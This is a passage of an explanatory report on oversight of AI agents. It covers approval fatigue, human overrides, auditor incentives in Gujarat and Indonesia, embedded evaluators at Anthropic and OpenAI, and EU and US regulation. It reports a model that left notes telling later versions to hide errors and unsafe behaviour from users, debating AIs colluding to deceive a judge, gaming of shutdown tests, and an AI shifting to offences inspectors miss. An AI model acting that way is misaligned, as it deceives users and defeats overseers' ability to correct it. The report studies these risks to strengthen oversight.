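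The percentages in the table come from lines fitted to the game results, and they may not describe real supervision well. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers that Engels and colleagues tested won barely half their games against the weakest guards, so the 10% depends heavily on the fitted lines. The escape in Wargames was a story generated by a third model. Debate works only if the debaters really oppose each other, but two capable AIs might agree to deceive the judge.

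The range from 9% to 52% matters more for the virtual world than any single figure, because an operator can choose which tasks to give an overseer. A weak monitor that has to decide whether an expulsion was fair must rely on its own judgement against the AI's. It needs only two records to check whether a resident had reported a message before the AI opened it. Engels and colleagues point out that extra intelligence stops helping once a player has mastered a game, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Matching two records is a task of that kind, provided that the AI can't alter either of them.

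### People who approve an agent's actions

People were to be the final check on the managing AI's irreversible actions, such as demolition. Many programmers already have this role with AI coding agents, which ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands,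 regardless of session length.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would block safe ones. Still, the decline over a session is a bad sign for any plan to have four people approve 200 of the managing AI's requests a day.

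Other evidence also points to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval request hadn't told the user what would happen. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains.

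People look harder at some questions than at others. The users who reject 3% of an agent's permission requests reject 39% of its plans. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, and users see fewer plans than permission requests. Oversight is therefore likely to work better if the managing AI's approvers consider one plan for a district, with a list of the buildings it would demolish, than if they are asked about each wall.

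Another way to reduce the number of requests is to let people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tried this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

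The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and about 15 points less than the automated review. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 improper actions that went through under the rules. Those 133 made up about 54% of all the overreach in that group, compared with about 40% under case-by-case approval. Yan compared the three arrangements as wholes, so the experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more.

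Most rows in the previous section's table of permissions similarly amount to "ask", because they send the AI's request to someone else. A rule of "never" would be more reliable wherever the operator can accept it. For the other permissions, an operator could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally slip its approvers a request they ought to refuse. The share of these requests they approve would show how much protection they provide.

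### People who override a machine's decision

An inattentive approver mostly leaves residents about as well off as they would be with no approver. An overseer who overrules good decisions can leave them worse off, and that was the main harm from oversight in the break-even calculation for the market plan. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes both tendencies. Automation bias makes people follow a machine's advice when they shouldn't, even if they have information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion makes them reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

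Studies of criminal justice contain examples of harmful overrides. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people predicted what defendants would do. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm, so they would have done better to copy it. Overrides can also be unfair. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites a study of pretrial risk scores in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to overrule a low-risk score if the defendant was Black than if the defendant was white.

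*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from work of this kind that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. It also cites evidence that a mistaken algorithm makes experts' judgements worse. A reviewer who reads the managing AI's finding of fraud before she reads the evidence might therefore do worse than one who never sees the finding. The operator could have her record her own view before she reads the finding.

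But some people do improve on the machine. Staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Discretion in the Loop* found suggestive evidence that college students did better because their advisers used discretion. *Man and machine* reports that a subset of judges outperforms an algorithm, apparently because they make good use of information it lacks.

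An override is more likely to help if the person knows something the machine doesn't, which would explain much of the disagreement among these studies. For example, a resident who has lived beside the accused for three years may know that the two accounts attributed to him belong to two brothers. An appeals reviewer who sees only the file the AI compiled has little to add and may introduce errors of her own.

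### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The overseers described so far were all trying to find the faults, but an inspector who is paid by those she inspects may prefer not to. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must have an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor, paid the fee and could hire someone else the following year.

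The state already certified auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But auditors and factory owners told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, and factories paid about 24,000 on average. Taking and analysing the samples properly cost more than that at most factories, so some auditors can't have been measuring everything they reported.

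Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try a different arrangement. Their trial covered 473 factories over two years. A random half carried on as before, and the other half got four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
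2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the readings and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

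The researchers also had the colleges re-check some of the factories that were under the old system, without telling the auditors. In those factories, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance were 80% less common, at about 6% of readings.

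Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest factories had reduced their pollution the most.

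The trial can't show which change improved the reports, because every factory in the reformed group got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but not re-checked, they could still take bribes. With re-checks alone, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. With random assignment and no fixed fee, the price of an audit might not cover the cost of measuring anything. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy improved reports further in the second year, but they hadn't randomised that change separately.

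Credit ratings suggest the problem isn't limited to Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied local teams that were about to surface roads with government grants in 608 Indonesian villages. Before building began, he told some of the villages, chosen at random, that the government's audit agency would certainly inspect their project. The usual chance of an inspection was about 4%.

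Afterwards he sent engineers to dig samples out of each road, price the materials and ask workers what they had earned. He compared the engineers' cost estimate with what each village claimed to have spent. On average, about 24% of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

Almost 20% of spending was still missing in the villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors mostly found faults in the paperwork, which would rarely have been enough to prove theft. In the audited villages, officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so they may have shifted from taking money to hiring family, which the auditors were less likely to question.

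Olken also tried asking villagers to watch the officials. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some villages also got anonymous comment forms. Neither measurably reduced the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers knew what they had earned and wanted the money. They had no effect on the money missing from spending on materials, which made up most of the budget. The comment forms reduced losses only when schools handed them out, bypassing the village government.

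The residents of the virtual world would probably show the same pattern. A shopkeeper would notice and report that her shop had disappeared, but no single resident would lose enough from secretly issued currency to go looking for it. To report misconduct, residents also need a channel that the AI doesn't run.

Outside audits may weaken this kind of vigilance. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in another paper titled *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment and found that the invitations and comment forms did substantially reduce missing money in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. Villagers may have assumed that the auditors would do the monitoring.

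### Which results apply to an AI

The findings about auditors in Gujarat apply to the inspection of AI with little adjustment, because the inspector is still a person or a company with a living to earn, whether the job is measuring smoke or reading expulsion files. An operator could pay into a pool, and someone else could choose the inspector by lot and set the fee. A second inspector could repeat a fifth of the checks. If the first had knowingly passed ten unjust expulsions, the chance that the second would recheck none of them would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

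Fees are only one source of pressure on inspectors. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack but still worried about its future access to companies. Replacing human inspectors with AI auditors, which earn nothing, wouldn't remove the pressure, because an operator that could choose among five of them might keep the one that found the least.

Re-checks are harder to copy than the way inspectors are paid. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but Shenoy and colleagues' auditors often disagreed about the same project. A re-check can show that an inspector missed an unreported message. But if two inspectors disagree about whether an expulsion was fair, either could be right, and paying the first to agree with the second might only teach the first to guess what the second will say.

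The changes in pollution and in missing money depended on what people feared. The Gujarat regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which cleaned up the most. The Indonesian officials had little reason to fear prison, but the auditors would read the findings aloud at an open village meeting. A managing AI has no neighbours who could shame it, and nobody has shown that it would care about being shut down the way a factory owner cares about closure.

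An operator is much more like the factory owner. It has money to lose and can change how its AI behaves, so a credible inspection backed by penalties might lead it to retrain the AI or restrict its permissions. The comparison fails where the AI, unlike a chimney, responds to the inspection. As with the jobs for officials' relatives, an AI could move from an offence that inspectors look for to one that they don't, whether it planned the change or training produced it.

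Accurate reports also achieve nothing unless someone uses them. Before the trial, Gujarat's regulator did little more than formally review audit reports, because it considered them unreliable. The factories then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following them up, but the court refused.

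## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal models, data or staff. AI companies began to admit embedded evaluators in 2026 and chose the evaluators themselves, as factories in Gujarat chose their own inspectors before the trial. The companies and some of the evaluators have published many of the terms they agreed to. These terms show how much oversight an AI company will accept when it can still refuse.

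### The September pledges

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all leading AI developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its models' alignment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same thing that day.

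"Employee-like" could mean many things, since a new engineer and a head of safety are both employees. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed six days later, is more precise. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them anything that depends on what they find.
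2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements known.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can talk to the company's board directly. The company can remove only certain kinds of sensitive information before publication, within a time limit.
4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
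5. Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Sensitive data about customers is an exception.

The letter doesn't rule out the company paying the evaluator. But an evaluator may be lenient with a company that can replace it, as the Gujarat auditors were with the factories they inspected. Secure funding is meant to prevent that.

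Some of the letter's signatories run evaluation organisations, including Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of the nonprofit research lab Transluce. They know what the work requires, but they also benefit if companies have to admit more evaluators. Two months later, Transluce accepted much less access than the letter calls for, which suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power.

### Why evaluators want to start before release

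Until recently, companies usually brought in outside testers only after training, shortly before launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. By then, a model may already have misbehaved during training or while the company's staff were using it.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes for its future versions while still in training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes these notes as advice to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI found the notes itself, but an outsider who tested only the finished model might have seen none if later training had removed the behaviour or the test gave the model no reason to write any.

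The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare incident also began in OpenAI's internal tests. Testing the released product, with its safeguards on, would probably not have revealed either problem.

Training records can also explain a good test result. TecnoAndroid cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, who argues that outsiders need such records to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown. Suppose an early version of the managing AI improperly opens private messages in 8 of 100 test cases, and the final version does so in none. The operator may have corrected the fault, or may have trained the AI on those 100 cases until the AI recognised them, and the final score would be the same either way. An evaluator with access to the training data could search it for the 100 cases, then write new ones.

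TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers think outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Such observers might have, but OpenAI's own staff had noticed warning signs and let the testing continue. An observer who noticed the same signs would have needed the authority to stop the test, or someone with that authority to report to.

### The terms of the agreements

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR had company laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. METR says it takes no money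 from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs permission to publish its review. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, where evaluators would receive more information and could publish without permission. Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

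OpenAI had already tried a stricter arrangement in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers' OpenAI devices never left the premises. The researchers found several vulnerabilities and gave the company a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

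On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in unusual detail. The table compares them with Apollo's terms and with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
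| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training records and intermediate versions, for agreed questions, models and periods | A handful of models with their chains of thought, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
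| Choice of staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, and Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team |
| Payment | None, by METR's account | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | A report under Transluce's control, on released models only |
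| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Escalation | METR can dispute redactions in public | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and a board committee, and can report refusals |
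| Described by | Reuters, UA.News, AFP | Mowshowitz, UA.News | Transluce |

The dash isn't evidence that OpenAI pays Apollo, or that it doesn't.

Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests to find out how well they detect problems such as deception and manipulation. It acknowledges that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can judge whether there might be problems in what it couldn't examine.

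The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around. If a pilot like Transluce's had covered GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release, the public would presumably have learned nothing from it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority would know. But that committee, while independent of the company's executives, is part of OpenAI's own governance.

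Apollo will look for subversion, which means a model working covertly against its developers' intentions or controls. It will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One of its two reports will cover the first claim, and the other will cover the rest.

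Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed an alarm in conversation, there might be no record of it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions.

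METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Apollo does in one respect, because it decides what to look for and how, within the access it agrees on with OpenAI. It will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards) and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI also plan an assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but they were still discussing its scope when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported on the agreements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

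Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse models' internal activity to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but a company that helps to repair a training run is in a poor position to judge the result.

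### Accenture and the question of money

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it also does other business. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic published the announcement on 18 September, the same day as the open letter that advised against choosing evaluators with other significant business ties.

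AFP reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", similar to the pool in the Gujarat trial. Until then, Accenture has reasons to avoid offending Anthropic. It could lose the evaluation contract and its other business with the company. It also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and an alarming report about Claude might make those businesses hesitate.

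Accenture's partnership with Anthropic isn't exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture can work for other AI developers and Anthropic can use other evaluators, which makes each less dependent on the other. But if Accenture became known as a harsh evaluator, other developers might not hire it.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still have other ties. AFP notes that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people have the skills to evaluate these models, and many of those people know one another, so it would be hard to find a competent evaluator with no connections. Disclosing the connections and admitting several evaluators with different ties would probably help more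 than searching for an evaluator with none.

### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Many AI safety researchers considered the November agreements much weaker than what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that employees help evaluators notice what they have overlooked.

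If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything of substance with them. This makes it hard to raise a concern in confidence.

Von Arx also pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Code and training data can show what a model did, but they may not show what people knew about it. In June, OpenAI's staff decided that a test could continue despite an alarm, and the best evidence of their reasons was probably in such messages.

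OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

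OpenAI reasonably fears leaks, because an evaluator who learns how it trains its models could later work for a competitor. This risk justifies some redactions and perhaps some restrictions on access to the most valuable designs. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose whom evaluators can interview, since the evaluators have already agreed to protect confidential information.

Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an assessment can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. Mowshowitz is more favourable. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations when nobody was forcing it to, but that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the agreements to its White House accord commitments instead, and Mowshowitz hopes the pilots will lead to fuller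 access.

As of late November, the agreements were better evidence of what OpenAI would accept than of what evaluators could find. Transluce planned to start in early December, so its six weeks would end around mid-January. It also plans a fuller assessment in 2027, when, Infobae reports, it expects to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Such a study might have shown whether OpenAI changed its standard between shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

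### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected the three of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with that researcher.

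OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also said it had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter, but didn't explain what the breach was. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's denial that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

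The researchers give a different account. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

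Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI enforces against everyone or OpenAI used the rule to remove critics. The researchers may also have broken the rule for reasons they thought were good.

The dismissals could make embedded evaluation less effective whichever account is right. An engineer deciding whether to tell Apollo about an ignored alarm knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside safety researchers, and that OpenAI won't explain exactly why. The Evaluator Forum's letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. A list of approved interviewees may reassure the people on it, who know that OpenAI permits the conversation, but it also lets OpenAI see who talked.

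Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR in November, but it was narrower than METR wanted. After the announcement, Korbak called the original promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He has a personal grievance, but he also knows more than most critics about how OpenAI works with evaluators.

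The dispute also shows why evaluators might want to see what companies are least willing to show them. The three researchers had warned that new model architectures could make AI systems harder to understand and control. Anthropic's agreement with METR, otherwise the most generous in the table, excludes model architecture. METR could still observe that a model's reasoning had become harder to read, but it might not learn in advance that a new design would cause this.

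### An evaluator inside the virtual world

Suppose the residents persuade the operator to admit an embedded evaluator after the managing AI expels 400 critics of a price rise. To find out whether the AI's aims, its judgement or the operator's orders were at fault, she would need to see:

- the AI's instructions, including any that the operator has since withdrawn
- the evidence and the recorded reasoning behind each expulsion, and similar cases in which the AI expelled nobody
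- records from the message server and the database, which the AI can't edit
- the training data and earlier versions of the AI, and a private copy of the current one on which to try invented cases
- staff messages about the price rise and the protests
- any employee who is willing to talk, without a manager in the room

An evaluator who examined only the AI could miss an order from the operator, and interviewing one approved employee would be a poor way to discover it. If she had only the staff messages, she might find no order and still not know whether the AI had misread the evidence.

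A clean report, like a clean test record, tells residents nothing if misconduct couldn't have changed it. Suppose they again think there is a 5% chance that the AI is abusing its powers, and that an evaluator with full access would discover an abuse 60% of the time and never report one that didn't exist. A clean report would lower the risk to

(0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%. If the operator could exclude the records that would reveal half of the abuses she could otherwise discover, she would discover an abuse only 30% of the time, and a clean report would lower the risk only to 3.6%. If it could remove any finding it disliked without her being able to say so, the report would always be clean and the risk would stay at 5%.

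An operator's right to block the whole report does less damage if residents know a report was due, because they would be suspicious if it never appeared. If the operator can also keep the evaluation secret, it avoids even that suspicion.

The rule about internal-only models would be especially harmful in the virtual world. The operator might use one version of the AI to talk to residents and another, which residents never talk to, to decide on expulsions. If the operator classified the second version as internal, the evaluator could publish a truthful report that described the first version as polite and helpful and left out the expulsions. Her agreement should therefore cover every version that affects residents, whether or not they can talk to it.

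Team size matters less than one might expect. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes the security consultant Jacob Krell, who objected after METR moved into Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with the material. Six people who spent four months only reviewing the managing AI's actions, at two minutes per action, would get through about 125,000, an eighth of what the AI does in a day. Krell is therefore right that they would leave almost everything unread.

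But a sample of 125,000 actions, drawn at random from the whole record, has a 95% chance of including misconduct even if there are only 24 cases in every million actions. An agreement like Apollo's, which covers agreed questions, models and periods, could instead limit the same six people to three quiet months in which the AI expelled hardly anyone. Residents would then learn nothing about the night of the expulsions, even if the six made no mistakes.

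The evaluator also needs someone to turn to if the operator refuses to give her a record. Transluce can appeal to a board committee, but if the operator's board had approved the expulsions, her appeal would go to the people she was investigating. She could instead send her unredacted report to a body appointed by the residents, provided its members had no shops or rivals of their own in the world. Even if she established that the expulsions were unjust, the 400 accounts would stay closed until the operator reopened them or someone with power over the operator ordered it to.

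## Regulators, courts and appeals for the people affected

Governments can give someone that power, and in 2026 several extended their authority over AI companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can now demand access to AI models and fine developers that refuse. In November California asked a court to order changes at OpenAI. But most of these powers apply to the companies that develop models. An expelled shopkeeper needs a rule that binds the operator and gets her account reopened.

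### The European Commission's powers over developers

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work and are used by other companies to build products. The managing AI would probably run on one. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), all providers must document certain information and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

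The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, can take four steps:

1. It asks the provider for documents and other information.
2. If the answers aren't sufficient, or if it suspects a risk on the scale of the whole EU, it evaluates the model.
3. It orders the provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's availability.
4. It fines the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

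The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a fine.

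Embedded evaluators have had to negotiate for access, but the European Commission can demand it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did, which would make it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

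The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It must consider whether the experts share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A consulting firm like Accenture would therefore have to explain its work for Anthropic even if the Commission wanted it to examine OpenAI. The provider can object to the Commission's choice.

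Before the Commission fines a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In an urgent case, it can act sooner and keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the law. The Commission must also protect business secrets, so the public might learn of a fine without seeing much of the evidence.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information and dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't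 published detailed summaries of their training content. These requests don't yet show how well the Commission can inspect a model.

Even a thorough inspection of the model wouldn't reveal an operator's order to expel critics.

### Laws and promises in the United States

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers of the most capable models. They must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare incident, far longer than the Act's deadline, though that incident may not have been serious enough for the Act to apply. The Act depends mainly on what developers report about themselves.

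Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. How much an audit requirement achieves depends on its terms. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 kinds of audit, from organic food labels to nursing homes. They concluded that if a company selects and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor can examine, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from the company's own internal review.

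Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells hiring software. HireVue commissioned an audit of its product, controlled the scope, and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the results. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit, as in the Gujarat trial. They also want a public board to supervise AI auditors, like the one the United States created for company auditors after the energy firm Enron collapsed.

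In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding. It may still have had an effect, since OpenAI cited it when it admitted four outside organisations in November. But a company that ended such an arrangement would risk only its reputation.

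| Rule | Whom it covers | Who inspects | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Providers of general-purpose models | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Corrective orders, restrictions, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | The state receives the developers' own reports | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
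| White House accord | Six companies | Outside auditors | Nothing enforceable |
| California's law on unfair competition | Businesses generally | The attorney general, by subpoena, and then a court | Court orders, penalties, loss of profits |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

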